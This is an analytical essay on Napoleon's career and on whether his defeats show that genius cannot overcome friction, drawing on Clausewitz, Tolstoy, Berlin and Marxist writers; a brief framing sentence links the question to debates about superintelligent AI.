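# Napoleon's rise and fall as evidence about whether genius can overcome friction

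## The question, Clausewitz's terms and the course of Napoleon's career

Napoleon Bonaparte (1769–1821) was a Corsican-born artillery officer who rose through the armies of the French Revolution, seized power in Paris in 1799 and crowned himself emperor in 1804. By 1807 he had beaten Austria, Prussia and Russia in turn, and most of the continent west of the Russian border was under his rule or allied with him, willingly or not. He then lost an army in Russia in 1812, control of Germany in 1813 and his throne in 1814. He returned to power in 1815 for about a hundred days and was defeated for the last time at Waterloo that June.

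Carl von Clausewitz, who had fought against Napoleon, called him "the greatest general of modern times" in *On War* (1832). The British general Jonathon Riley is more grudging in *Napoleon as a General* (2007). He points out that for most of twenty years Napoleon faced badly coordinated coalitions, inefficient armies and elderly, second-rate generals, and only had to be better than they were. Riley still grants that Napoleon may have been a master of campaigning. The usual ranking can therefore stand, but a long run of wins against weak opposition may exaggerate how far ahead he was.

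Did Napoleon, the ablest commander of his age, lose because no amount of ability is enough in war, or because he had the limits of one human body and mind? People who doubt that a superintelligent AI could seize power by cleverness can cite him as a precedent, and people who fear it can answer that his weaknesses were human ones. Either inference depends on why he lost, and historians attribute his defeat to several causes at once.

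The friction reading is the view that supply, chance and enemy response brought Napoleon down and would limit any commander, however able. Horses die without fodder and rain ruins roads no matter who commands, and beaten enemies copy the methods that beat them. If this view is right, his plans in the losing years should look about as good as those in the winning years, and an even abler commander in his place would also have lost, perhaps a little later.

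On the human-limits reading, Napoleon failed because of his own limits. He tired, fell ill and grew older. He insisted on directing everything himself but could be in only one place, so he had to leave the rest to his marshals, his highest-ranking officers, who often blundered. If this is right, the defeats should cluster where he was exhausted, sick, absent or poorly served, and a commander without those limits should have done much better with the same troops on the same roads. Both readings are probably partly true for several of the campaigns.

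### Friction and genius in *On War*

Clausewitz (1780–1831) experienced both defeat and victory in these wars. He was a Prussian officer in 1806, when Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army within weeks. In 1812 he joined the Russians because Prussia was by then supplying troops to Napoleon. In 1815 he was chief of staff of a Prussian corps in the Waterloo campaign. He wrote studies of the campaigns of 1812, 1814 and 1815, as well as *On War*, which his widow published, unfinished, the year after he died.

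Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that make action fall short of the plan, and that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. In his example, a traveller plans to cover two more stages before night, four or five leagues with post-horses on the high road. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the road is poor and it gets dark, and after these minor setbacks he is glad to reach some miserable lodging.

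An army meets the same kind of difficulties as Clausewitz's traveller, many thousands of times over. A battalion consists of individual men, so although in theory it moves as one on its commander's order, any one of them can cause a delay. Danger and fatigue make the delays worse. This friction is not confined to a few points, as it is in a machine, so chance can affect every part of an army's action. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz compares action in war to movement in water. Just as a man immersed in water cannot easily perform even so natural a movement as walking, a man of ordinary powers cannot keep up even a mediocre standard in war.

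Friction affects both sides, so by itself it does not explain why one of them loses unless it weighs more on that side. Clausewitz observes that the difficulty of knowing the ground is equal for the two armies only in the abstract, since the defender usually knows it much better. An invader far from home faces more friction than the people he is invading.

The comparison also doesn't settle how much of the resistance comes from the water and how much from the swimmer. Clausewitz groups danger, physical exertion, bad information and friction in the narrow sense together as "general friction". Rain and distance would hamper anyone, and soldiers' fear and exhaustion would hamper any commander who had to work through them. Only the commander's own fatigue, the limits of what one mind can take in, and some of the errors of the officers he had to rely on clearly support the human-limits reading.

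Bad information in war is now called the fog of war, meaning a commander's uncertainty about the enemy, the ground and his own forces. Clausewitz never used the phrase, as The Bulwark's *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse* points out, though writers habitually credit him with it. Kiesling uses this habit to show how readers' expectations of *On War* can obscure what it says. The idea is certainly Clausewitz's. He reckoned that three quarters of the things on which a commander must base his action are more or less hidden, and he compared planning to working in a twilight that, like fog or moonshine, makes things look bigger and stranger than they are. Reports do not remove the uncertainty, because many contradict one another and more are false. Clausewitz thought that fear multiplied the falsehoods, since people believe bad news more readily than good.

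Military genius lets a commander act well despite all this. Clausewitz uses the term for a harmonious combination of powers of intellect and temperament, not for intelligence alone. One power may predominate, but none may work against the rest. Two of them matter most when the unexpected happens. Coup d'oeil (French for "glance") is the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would reach only after long study. Resolution is the courage to act on that truth while doubts remain. Clausewitz cites with approval Napoleon's remark that many of a general's decisions would make mathematical problems worthy of Newton or Euler. Unlike Newton, a general often has to decide before the data arrive.

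Rapin (2023), in *Shrewdness, coup d’œil, and genius*, traces the military use of "coup d'oeil" to the French writer Folard in the 1720s, who formally defined it as little more than an eye for terrain. Clausewitz made it a quality of the mind rather than the eye, and Rapin interprets the "truth" in Clausewitz's definition as the right decision. According to Clausewitz, most generals have a practised intuition that is more or less accurate, while the intuition of great generals is always right. Taken literally, that would answer the question about Napoleon by definition, since any general who erred would not count as a genius. It is safer to judge his ability from the campaigns he won and then ask how much it helped him in the ones he lost.

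Clausewitz thought genius could reduce friction but not abolish it. He wrote that a powerful will overcomes obstacles but also wears down the army. A good general needs to understand friction so that he can overcome it where possible and not expect a precision that it makes impossible. His heaviest burden comes from his own side. Fresh, confident troops need little driving, but as their strength fails, he has to keep the whole army moving by force of will. The only lubricant Clausewitz saw for friction was an army's habituation to war, which no general can give it at once.

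So part of what looks like a commander's skill depends on his troops, and he can lose it when he loses them. According to Riley, after losing his veterans in the Russian campaign, Napoleon on the offensive no longer tried to bring separated corps together on the battlefield in the enemy's presence. (A corps was a force of roughly 15,000 to 30,000 men with its own infantry, cavalry and guns.) He presumably understood the manoeuvre as well as ever, but it needed one corps to hold on alone until the others arrived, and he could not count on the new men to do that.

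### Four causes of defeat

An account of Napoleon's failures should distinguish four causes that are easily lumped together as "friction": friction proper, inferior resources, an enemy who adapts, and badly chosen aims. Defeats from different causes are different evidence about genius.

Friction in the strict sense is at work when a sound plan backed by sufficient force still fails because orders go astray or guns get stuck in the mud. The best support for the friction reading would be enough cases of this kind from campaigns in which the commander was healthy and attentive.

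Being outnumbered is a separate problem from friction. Clausewitz wrote that modern military history has no example of an army beating another twice its size, though elsewhere in the book he allows two exceptions, Frederick the Great's victories at Rossbach and Leuthen in 1757. He noted that in every great battle Napoleon won, except Dresden in August 1813, his army was larger than the enemy's or not much smaller. At Leipzig two months later Napoleon had, by Clausewitz's count, 160,000 men against 280,000, and lost. These cases suggest that, between European armies with similar weapons and training, the odds a commander's ability could overcome on the day of battle were usually limited to roughly something less than two to one. Ability also mattered before the battle, since much of Napoleon's skill went into having the larger force at the right place. A shortage of men can also result from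 a mistake made a year earlier, in which case it counts against the commander's judgment.

Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt. Clausewitz lists the enemy's "living reaction" separately from the uncertainty of information because the interplay of two wills by its nature upsets any regular plan. The Prussian staff, for example, learned a good deal between 1805 and 1813. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Five Things That Helped Carl von Clausewitz Become A Great Strategic Thinker*, the French Revolution's way of war first startled the old monarchies, which then struggled to recreate its conditions to beat Napoleon. Defeat by an enemy who has adapted is evidence more about how long an advantage lasts than about how large it was. It also requires opponents who survive their own defeats and have several years to learn.

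A commander can also do everything well in pursuit of an aim he should never have had. Clausewitz counts the choice of aims as part of genius, because at the highest rank a general also becomes a statesman. He therefore does not consider Charles XII of Sweden a genius, since Charles, who lost his army fighting Russia in 1709, could not subordinate military force to a higher judgment. By that standard, a defeat caused by bad aims shows a gap in Napoleon's own ability and is poor evidence that ability as such has limits. Nor is it straightforward evidence for the human-limits reading, because although pride and ambition are human, a tireless commander with a perfect staff could still choose the wrong war.

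The causes also affect one another. Riley blames Napoleon's fall on three over-reaches: the Continental System (his ban on British trade with Europe), the occupation of Spain and the invasion of Russia. All three are matters of aim. Yet in Riley's account, Spain mattered so much partly because it tied down 200,000 troops whom Napoleon needed elsewhere, which is a matter of resources, and Russia because he could not supply 600,000 men over such distances, which is largely friction. Bad aims gave him longer supply lines and more enemies. It is therefore better to ask which of the four causes, if removed, would have changed a campaign's result than to assign each campaign a single cause.

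### The campaigns, 1796 to 1815

- 1796–1797, Italy. Napoleon, aged 26, took over France's neglected Army of Italy, drove the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia out of the war within weeks and beat one Austrian army after another as they tried to relieve the fortress of Mantua. Austria made peace in October 1797.
- 1798–1799, Egypt and Syria. He landed in Egypt in July 1798 and defeated its Mamluk rulers, but a British fleet under Nelson destroyed his ships on 1 August and cut him off. He failed to take Acre from the Ottomans, left his army behind in August 1799 and seized power in Paris that November.
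- 1800, Italy again. He crossed the Alps into the rear of an Austrian army and beat it, narrowly, at Marengo on 14 June. Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802. Britain and France were at war again from May 1803.
- 1805, against Austria and Russia, with Britain as their ally. He marched the Grande Armée, the main field army under his own command, from the Channel coast to the Danube, captured an Austrian army at Ulm in October and beat the Austrians and Russians together at Austerlitz on 2 December. Nelson's victory at Trafalgar on 21 October ended any realistic prospect of invading Britain.
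- 1806–1807, against Prussia and Russia. The French broke the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October 1806, and in November Napoleon began the Continental System. He fought the Russians to a bloody draw at Eylau in February 1807 and beat them at Friedland on 14 June. Tsar Alexander I made peace at Tilsit in July and became his ally.
- 1807–1814, Portugal and Spain. French troops entered Portugal in November 1807. In 1808 Napoleon put his brother Joseph on the Spanish throne, Spaniards rose against the French, and a British army landed in Portugal. He campaigned there in person only from November 1808 to January 1809. Wellington's British, Portuguese and Spanish army won at Vitoria in June 1813 and crossed into France that October.
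- 1809, against Austria. Austria attacked in April. Archduke Charles repulsed Napoleon at Aspern-Essling, near Vienna, on 21–22 May, and Napoleon beat him at Wagram on 5–6 July at heavy cost.
- 1812, Russia. The Grande Armée began to cross the river Niemen on 24 June, fought the Russians at Borodino on 7 September and entered Moscow a week later. Alexander would not negotiate. Napoleon left Moscow on 19 October, and only a small part of his army got out of Russia.
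- 1813, Germany. Prussia changed sides and joined Russia and Britain in the Sixth Coalition. Napoleon won at Lützen and Bautzen in May and agreed to an armistice in June. Austria joined the coalition in August. He won at Dresden on 26–27 August while the allies beat several of his subordinates elsewhere. Their armies then converged on him at Leipzig on 16–19 October, and he retreated across the Rhine.
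- 1814, France. The allies invaded around the New Year. Napoleon beat parts of their forces in quick succession in February with a much smaller army, but the allies entered Paris on 31 March. He abdicated in April, and they gave him the island of Elba to rule.
- 1815, the Hundred Days. He landed in France on 1 March and was back in Paris on 20 March. On 15 June he crossed into what is now Belgium, hoping to beat Wellington's army and Blücher's Prussians before the Austrians and Russians could arrive. He defeated Blücher at Ligny on 16 June and lost to both of them at Waterloo two days later. The British shipped him to St Helena, in the South Atlantic, where he died in 1821.

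## What the Revolution gave Napoleon and what he added

Before Napoleon took command of the Army of Italy in March 1796, other French generals had already conquered Belgium, overrun the Dutch Republic and forced Prussia to make peace. Napoleon's only notable role in the war until then had been as an artillery officer at the siege of Toulon in 1793. France could evidently beat the old monarchies without him. If he won his victories up to 1807 mainly because of the army he inherited, his later defeats are weak evidence about genius, because his earlier success had not depended much on it.

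### The army he inherited

In August 1793 the Convention, the revolutionary parliament, decreed a levée en masse, or mass levy, which took unmarried men aged 18 to 25 first. Within about a year France had about 750,000 men under arms, and a law of 1798 made conscription by age group permanent. Austria and Prussia also conscripted, but they exempted much of the population and kept soldiers for very long terms. Trained soldiers were expensive and slow to replace, which gave Austrian and Prussian generals a reason to avoid battle. TheCollector's *How Did Napoleon Bonaparte Build the Greatest Army of Its Era?* reports the historian Gunther Rothenberg's view that most wars before the Revolution ended without many bloody battles because states lacked the money and resources for them. French generals could now replace their losses and fight more often.

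The revolutionary armies needed more than numbers and enthusiasm. In *The Bayonets of the Republic*, Lynn studied the Armée du Nord, the largest of the armies guarding the French frontiers, and found that its effectiveness owed a great deal to factors such as discipline, the selection of officers and a flexible use of line, column and skirmishers. He rejected the old picture of unskilled patriots who won by bayonet charges. Lazare Carnot, who directed the war effort from August 1793, organised the arms and supplies for armies of this size. In the same period the government brigaded battalions of old regulars with battalions of recruits, so that the recruits learned from trained soldiers.

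Promotion by merit began partly as a necessity. The royal army had reserved most commissions for men from old noble families, and when more than half of its officers left after 1789, men who could do the job replaced them. The eighteen marshals whom Napoleon named in May 1804 included former smugglers and fencing masters, according to a Hoover Institution account. *Innovator or Imitator* (Wasson, 1998) reports that officers in the Austrian and Russian armies owed their posts to social standing and the ability to pay. As a result, French commanders were younger. In 1805 Napoleon and his corps commanders Ney, Soult and Lannes were all 36, whereas the Duke of Brunswick, who led the Prussians the next year, was 71.

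The guns gave France less of an advantage than the officers did. From 1765 Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval shortened and lightened the French field guns and standardised their carriages, so that crews could move them about a battlefield quickly. But Austria already had light field guns, and Gribeauval had served with its artillery in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763).

French officers had also spent a generation rethinking how an army should march. Pierre de Bourcet, who ran the staff school at Grenoble, circulated a manuscript on mountain warfare around 1771. He advised a general to advance in several columns across a front of 25 to 30 miles, threaten many points at once, and reunite at one of them before the defender could concentrate there. He also wanted each plan to have several branches, so that the general could switch if the enemy surprised him. The Comte de Guibert, in a 1772 essay, called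 for permanent divisions, each with several regiments under its own general. Each division would march by its own road and go straight from the march into line of battle. France adopted permanent divisions in the 1790s. As late as 1805, by Wasson's account, the Austrians and Russians had no permanent formation above the regiment, and their training stopped at regimental drill.

Guibert also urged armies to shed their baggage and feed themselves from the country they crossed. The Revolution's armies did so because their government could not feed them. Wasson contrasts this with the allies' slow supply trains, but Riley cites Martin van Creveld's finding that supply vehicles made up almost exactly the same proportion of the French and Austrian armies in 1805. All European armies took food from the land, but the French were better at it. Marching by several roads helped, because each column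 had fresh villages to strip.

### How the corps system worked

Napoleon ordered the formation of permanent corps in March 1800. A typical corps had two to four infantry divisions, a cavalry division and its own reserve of guns.

1. The corps march apart, on parallel roads a day or two from one another, behind a screen of cavalry. The enemy cannot tell where they are heading and spreads out to cover every approach.
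2. Whichever corps meets the enemy first engages him and holds him in place. Because it has all arms, it should survive for about a day even against a whole army.
3. The others converge, if possible on the enemy's flank or rear, so that he finds himself fighting an army where he had seen a detachment.

The distance between corps has to match how long each can fight alone. French corps in 1805 averaged about 30 kilometres a day, so a corps that can hold out for a day is safe only if its neighbours are within roughly that distance, and closer still if they are to arrive in time to help. Within that limit the commander does not need to know exactly where the enemy is, since any corps can serve as the advance guard. The organisation thus let a general act well on poor information, which was part of what Clausewitz expected of genius.

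Napoleon used the system in two main ways. Against a single army, he would distract it in front and march his main force into its rear, a manoeuvre the historian David Chandler counted at least thirty times between 1796 and 1815. Against two armies, he would drive between them, hold off one with a detachment, and beat the other with most of his strength. This central position gave him interior lines, meaning he could reach either enemy faster than they could reach each other.

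### Ulm and Austerlitz

The campaign of 1805 shows both patterns. In September an Austrian army of about 72,000 under Archduke Ferdinand and General Mack entered Bavaria and pushed on to Ulm, on the upper Danube, to wait for some 70,000 Russians. Napoleon had to reach the Austrians before the Russians did. His corps started from the Channel coast and Hanover and reached the Rhine in late September on a front of over 200 kilometres. The force that moved from the Rhine to the Danube numbered 210,000 men, according to *War Classic*, Goodlad's (2022) retrospective on Chandler's *The Campaigns of Napoleon* (1966).

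Marshal Lannes's corps and part of Marshal Murat's cavalry feigned the attack Mack expected from the west, through the Black Forest. The rest of the army marched east, well to the north of him, then wheeled south from 2 October and narrowed its front to about 90 kilometres as it crossed the Danube behind him. Two corps continued to Munich and the river Isar to block the Russians. Wasson says the leading Russian army, under Kutuzov, had averaged six miles a day on its way from Poland. The French had surrounded Ulm by 15 October, and Mack surrendered on the 20th, 26 days after they began crossing the Rhine. Wasson estimates that the French took up to 60,000 prisoners in the campaign.

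The encirclement nearly failed before it was complete. While most of the army was south of the Danube, a single French division under General Dupont faced 25,000 Austrians alone on the north bank. It counterattacked repeatedly, held them for the day and then withdrew. Wasson credits Dupont's success to the divisional system and two years of training in large-unit manoeuvre. The army had those two years because it was camped at Boulogne, waiting to invade England. The National Interest's *What Napoleon Can Teach Western Land Forces About Winning Hybrid Wars* notes that Ulm was the only campaign Napoleon won without a major battle and the only one that followed such a long period of training and reorganisation. Dupont's stand suggests that the training mattered when the plan went wrong, though one case cannot prove a connection.

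At Austerlitz, six weeks later, Napoleon used the dispersal of his corps to lure the enemy into attacking. In late November he had little more than 50,000 men near Brünn, in Moravia, and the Austrians and Russians thought him weak enough to attack. He then called in his outlying corps. The leading division of Davout's corps covered 140 kilometres in just over 48 hours, and by 2 December Napoleon had about 73,000 men against some 85,000. He kept his right wing thin to draw the allied attack there. Once the allies had moved much of their centre off the Pratzen Heights to attack it, Marshal Soult's corps climbed the heights, broke through, and helped destroy the allied left from behind. The allies lost about 27,000 men and the French about 9,000.

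The army provided the speed at Austerlitz, but Napoleon chose the ground, invited the enemy to attack and timed Soult's advance, decisions he could not have found in any manual by Guibert or Bourcet.

### French victories without him

Other commanders won great battles with these institutions. Masséna commanded in Switzerland in September 1799, when one Russian army stood at Zurich and another, under Suvorov, was crossing the Alps to join it. He attacked at Zurich on the 25th and broke the first army before the second could arrive. Masséna used the central position as Napoleon would have, while Napoleon was at sea on his way back from Egypt.

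Moreau's victory at Hohenlinden, in Bavaria, on 3 December 1800 bears more directly on Napoleon's reputation. The armies were about equal. The Austrians came through a forest in separate columns, and Moreau held the edge of the woods while one of his divisions attacked their main column from behind. A Hoover Institution summary treats Napoleon's victory at Marengo that June as the battle that led to the peace of 1801, but Austria went on fighting after Marengo and asked for an armistice within weeks of Hohenlinden. Napoleon also won only narrowly at Marengo. Schneid (2026), in *The Importance of the Battle of Marengo*, says that Napoleon at first underestimated his enemy, and stresses that he needed timely reinforcements.

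In October 1806 Napoleon advanced into Saxony with about 180,000 men in three parallel columns, unsure where the Prussians were. On the 13th he found them on his left and turned the whole formation towards them. The next day, at Jena, he beat what he took to be their main army. The main army was in fact at Auerstedt, a few hours' march to the north. There Davout, with a single corps of about 27,000, met 50,000 to 60,000 Prussians under Brunswick. Davout held, then attacked and drove them from the field. He lost about 7,000 men.

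That is close to the two-to-one odds that Clausewitz thought almost impossible to beat. The French won partly because Brunswick was mortally wounded in the morning and the Prussians kept much of their reserve out of the fight. Even so, Auerstedt is the best evidence for the institutions, because Napoleon had misread the situation and his army still won when a corps did what it was designed to do. But the victory also depended on Davout. Marshal Bernadotte had another corps within reach of both battles that day and took part in neither.

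### The same troops under other generals

Comparing what different commanders did with similar French troops is a fairer test of Napoleon's own contribution. The Army of Italy in 1796 comes closest to a controlled trial. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, it had about 58,000 hungry, badly clothed men spread along the coast between Marseilles and the Genoa area. They were experienced soldiers who had beaten the Austrians at Loano the previous November under General Schérer, but he had not followed up the victory. Napoleon replaced him on 27 March. On 12 April he attacked at Montenotte, where the Austrian and Piedmontese armies joined, pushed them apart, and turned on the Piedmontese, who signed an armistice on 28 April. He was in Milan by mid-May.

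Napoleon inherited his troops, supplies and most of his senior officers from Schérer, so the main change on the French side was the commander.

France had meant Italy to be the lesser front that year and made its main effort in Germany, where Jourdan and Moreau together commanded about 150,000 men. Archduke Charles of Austria beat Jourdan in August and September, and by the end of October both French armies were back across the Rhine. In 1799, with Napoleon in Egypt, Schérer returned to command in Italy and lost at Magnano in April. Moreau, Macdonald and Joubert lost further battles there, and by the end of August the French held little of the country beyond Genoa and its coast.

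These comparisons favour Napoleon, but each has a confounding factor. In 1796 he faced the 70-year-old Beaulieu and two allies who distrusted each other, while Jourdan and Moreau faced Austria's best general. In 1799 the French in Italy were outnumbered and faced Suvorov. Moreau lost in Italy that year but won at Hohenlinden the next, which shows how much circumstances counted. Napoleon stands apart from Moreau and Masséna because he won so often, against a succession of Austrian commanders in 1796 and 1797 and then against three great powers in turn. By Chandler's count, as Goodlad reports it, he lost only six of 34 major battles.

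From 1799 Napoleon also held political power, an advantage that was neither a legacy of the Revolution's army nor exactly a talent. DiMichele (2023), in *Napoleon Revisited*, points out that he answered to a government in the 1790s but essentially was the government by 1806. Wellington said that Napoleon's presence on the field was worth 40,000 men, but later called this a loose way of talking and explained that he had partly meant the power of a general who was also sovereign. *Napoleon Apex of the Military Revolution* repeats the original remark, which is often taken as a measure of Napoleon's genius.

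### What the historians disagree about

Whether Napoleon was an innovator is partly a separate question from how able he was. Chandler wrote that he "added little to the art of war" except victory, yet the subtitle of his book calls Napoleon history's greatest soldier. Chandler thought Napoleon took his ideas from others and applied them better than anyone else could. Wasson answers that the scale was new, because Bourcet had in mind fronts of 25 to 30 miles in mountain country and would have considered the dispersion of 1805 reckless on open ground.

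Wasson's comparison leaves out the armies of the 1790s. According to Weapons and Warfare, their divisions already combined infantry, cavalry and guns, temporary corps existed, and generals such as Kléber in 1794 led two divisions at once. Napoleon's corps look like a smaller change when compared with those armies. But nobody before 1805 had moved seven corps across southern Germany under a single plan.

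The dispute over how Napoleon won matters more. Connelly, in *Blundering to Glory*, describes a scrambler whose every plan broke down or changed in the field, and who won by waiting for the enemy's mistake and improvising. Connelly thinks this improvising made him great. The historian Peter Paret, quoted in Five Books' *Books by Owen Connelly*, called the thesis original and said that where Connelly had to speculate, his guesses were informed. DiMichele takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks Napoleon seemed to improvise because he had worked through so many possibilities beforehand that he was ready for whichever one occurred, and that hard work and speed explain more than genius does.

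The campaigns partly support both accounts. In 1806 Napoleon did not know where the Prussians were, as Connelly would expect, but he had arranged his columns so that it hardly mattered, which is DiMichele's point. At Marengo he had made no such preparation and nearly lost. On either account he was unusually good at coping with friction, whether by preparing for it or by improvising.

Jeremy Black gives Napoleon less credit. According to *A magisterial study of war and strategy* (2023), The Critic's review of Black's history of these wars, Black portrays him as a skilled tactician but an unimaginative leader and a lucky gambler. Black also stresses that Austria repeatedly beat the French in the 1790s and that both the Austrian and Prussian armies had developed since the Seven Years' War. That counts against the idea that French institutions alone made victory easy. If Austria could beat ordinary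 French generals but kept losing to Napoleon, he must have added something.

### Whether the advantage could last

Rivals could copy the institutions, though slowly. An army could adopt corps within a year or two, but a king who introduced mass conscription had to arm subjects he might not trust, and promotion by merit offended the nobles who officered his army. Austria reorganised its army into corps in time for the war of 1809, and Prussia began its reforms after 1806. Wasson writes that the French advantage remained decisive "until at least 1807".

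Austria could not copy Napoleon's talent, but copying the corps system would still have reduced his advantage, because much of his skill lay in exploiting an opponent's slowness. He could march into Mack's rear because Mack's army was too clumsy to escape or strike back in time. An army organized in corps is harder to trap, since one corps can hold off the pursuit while the others escape. Once his enemies could do this, the same insight would have gained him less, and he would have had to rely more on frontal fighting to win.

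The war of 1809 went much like that. Archduke Charles repulsed Napoleon at Aspern-Essling, and withdrew his army in reasonable order after losing at Wagram. Each side lost more than 30,000 men at Wagram, whereas at Ulm the French had removed an Austrian army from the war with little fighting. The Austrian reforms explain only part of the difference, because the French army had also got worse. Many of the men who had trained at Boulogne were dead or in Spain by then, and raw conscripts and allied contingents had replaced them.

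## Whether commanders matter at all: Tolstoy's argument and the statistics

Comparing Napoleon with Jourdan or Schérer makes sense only if a general's decisions can change the result of a war. In *War and Peace* (1869), his novel about Russia's wars with Napoleon, Leo Tolstoy argues at length that commanders do not cause what happens under their command. If he is right, neither Napoleon's victories nor his defeats are evidence about genius.

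### Tolstoy's argument

Tolstoy spreads the argument over many chapters. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An event such as the invasion of Russia consists of the acts of a vast number of people, and it happens only if nearly all of them go along with it. Napoleon shot nobody at Borodino. Soldiers did the killing and drivers brought up the guns, each for his own reasons.
2. An order applies to one moment, never to a whole campaign, and it takes effect only if circumstances and subordinates allow. The commander cannot know in advance which of his orders they will allow.
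3. Commanders give a great many orders, and most come to nothing. Afterwards people forget those and remember the few that matched what happened, so the orders seem to have produced the event.
4. Orders are therefore not the causes of events, and so-called great men are only labels that give events their names.

For the third step, Tolstoy points out that Napoleon spent more time and effort preparing to invade England than on any other project, but never attempted the invasion. Instead he invaded Russia, a country he had repeatedly said he wanted as an ally.

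Tolstoy also accuses historians of mistaking coincidence for cause. He hears church bells whenever his watch reaches ten, but the watch does not ring them, and he argues that finding conquerors wherever there are wars does not prove that conquerors cause wars. He wants historians to set aside kings and generals, study the small inclinations of ordinary individuals, and add them up as calculus adds up infinitely small quantities.

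Tolstoy is right that a war depends on the wills of many men, but it does not follow that a commander's will matters no more than a soldier's. He says that a French corporal's unwillingness to serve a second term seems to him as much a cause of the war as Napoleon's refusal to pull back behind the Vistula. But for the corporal's unwillingness to stop the war, Tolstoy has to add a second corporal, a third and a thousandth, while Napoleon could have stopped it alone. The soldiers' wills are also not independent of one another, since an order can change thousands of them at once. In August 1805 the army at Boulogne was waiting to cross to England, and a few weeks later it was on its way to the Danube because Napoleon had ordered it there.

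Tolstoy would answer that soldiers obey only the orders they are already inclined to obey. He claims that if Napoleon had forbidden his men to fight at Borodino, they would have killed him and fought anyway. Nobody can check that, but a commander's power does depend on consent. In April 1814 Napoleon's marshals refused to march on Paris, and he abdicated. Still, consent only limits which orders a commander can give, and he chooses among them.

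The third step is a stronger objection, at least to the usual way of praising generals. Tolstoy says that Napoleon's plan for Borodino was no worse than the plans he had won with before, and that it looks worse only because this time he did not win. He calls the Austrian staff officer Weyrother's plan for the allies at Austerlitz a model of its kind, and says that critics then condemned it for being too thorough. Both judgments are debatable. But historians who know the result will tend to find brilliance in the winner's orders, so the better evidence about Napoleon does not require anyone to grade his plans.

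### The orders at Borodino

Tolstoy's main test case is the battle of Borodino, west of Moscow, on 7 September 1812. Napoleon had dictated his dispositions the day before. Tolstoy finds four orders in them and says that not one "was, or could be, carried out".

- A total of 102 guns were to bombard the Russian earthworks from positions that Napoleon had chosen. The shot fell short, and the nearest commander moved the guns forward against instructions.
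- Prince Poniatowski was to advance through a wood and turn the Russian left. He met a Russian force under Tuchkov in the wood and could not get past it.
- General Compans's division was to come through the wood and seize the first of the flèches, the arrow-shaped earthworks on the Russian left. It had to re-form under grapeshot as it came out of the trees, and the Russians drove it back.
- Eugène, Napoleon's stepson and viceroy in Italy, was to take Borodino village, cross the river and join two other divisions in attacking the main redoubt. He got through the village, but the Russians drove him back to the river. The two divisions failed too, and the redoubt fell only late in the battle, to cavalry.

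The dispositions added that further orders would follow according to the enemy's movements. Tolstoy thinks this was impossible as well. Napoleon stood two thirds of a mile from the flèches and more than a mile from the village, with smoke and mist over both. In Tolstoy's account, an aide from Marshal Murat reported that the French held the bridge at Borodino and asked whether they should cross. Napoleon told them to form up on the far side and wait, but the Russians had retaken and burned the bridge almost as soon as the aide left it. Another aide reported that an attack on the flèches had failed and that Davout was dead, but other French troops had just recaptured the flèches and Davout was only bruised. The marshals were closer to the fighting, but their orders seldom took effect either.

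Tolstoy was a novelist with a case to make, but he had served as an artillery officer at Sevastopol, and he describes what Clausewitz called friction and uncertainty of information. His account shows that Napoleon had little control over the battle once it began, but not that his orders made no difference, because Tolstoy counts an order as a failure unless the troops carried it out as written and at the first attempt. By evening the French held the village, the flèches and the redoubt, the objectives of three of the four orders. The officer who moved the guns forward disobeyed the letter of his instructions in order to do what Napoleon wanted.

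A commander's refusals are also orders, and they are much easier to carry out. Tolstoy mentions that Davout proposed turning the Russian left and that Napoleon refused without giving a reason, so the French attacked mostly from the front. Late in the day Napoleon also refused to send in the Imperial Guard, his last reserve. Tolstoy argues that the whole army knew the Guard could not go in because the troops' spirits were too low. That argument does not apply to Davout's proposal, since Davout was an experienced corps commander and made it before the battle began.

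### Berlin's reading, and whether someone else would have done it

Many readers skip the chapters that set out Tolstoy's theory, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin took it seriously in *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953). The title comes from a line of Greek verse in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Berlin hypothesizes that Tolstoy was by nature a fox but believed in being a hedgehog. Tolstoy saw particular people and moments with unusual clarity, but he wanted a single law that would explain them all and never found one. In a passage quoted by the book-review site Brothers Judd, Berlin describes Tolstoy as attacking the "great illusion" that individuals can understand and control the course of events by their own resources.

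On this reading, Tolstoy is mainly arguing that too many small causes are at work for anyone to know them, let alone direct them. That is more plausible than the claim that leaders are labels for events, and it is close to what Clausewitz thought. But one general could still know or guess somewhat more than another, and in a war between two armies a modest advantage in judgment may be enough to win.

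Kirk Center's *The Tolstoy Locomotive* objects that Berlin treats Tolstoy's philosophy as separate from the novel, when Tolstoy wove it into the story. If so, the story should support the philosophy, but Kutuzov, the Russian commander, is hard to reconcile with it. Tolstoy makes him wise because he knows how little he can direct and attends to his army's spirit instead, yet a commander who helps his country by being patient still makes a difference. Berlin also noticed that Kutuzov was a sly, feeble old pleasure-seeker in the early drafts, which was closer to the historical record, and that Tolstoy later turned him into a symbol of the Russian people.

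Marxists made a different version of the argument, accepting that someone has to command but holding that it does not much matter who. Friedrich Engels wrote in a letter to Borgius of January 1894 that it was an accident that this particular Corsican became the military dictator France needed. Without him, "another would have filled the place". As proof, he claimed that such a man had always appeared when he was needed, and cited Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. But his list includes only cases in which someone did appear, so it would leave out any country that needed a Cromwell and never got one.

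The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov developed the idea in an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history. He argued that if a bullet had killed Napoleon at Arcole, in Italy, in 1796, other generals would have done what he did, though probably with less talent and less brilliant victories. He thought the Republic would still have won its wars because it had the best soldiers in Europe. In 1799 Sieyès, the politician who planned that year's coup, was looking for a "good sword" to restore order. He first thought of General Joubert, and after Joubert died in battle at Novi, people mentioned Moreau, Macdonald and Bernadotte before Napoleon.

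Plekhanov also argues that Napoleon looks unique because of an optical illusion. Once Napoleon was military ruler, no other soldier could show what he would have done in that post. People also credit Napoleon personally with the power of the society that raised him up. Plekhanov notes that among the Revolution's other commanders, Lannes was a dyer in 1789, Bessières a barber, and Masséna and Ney non-commissioned officers. Under the old monarchy, he argues, nobody would have suspected they had military talent.

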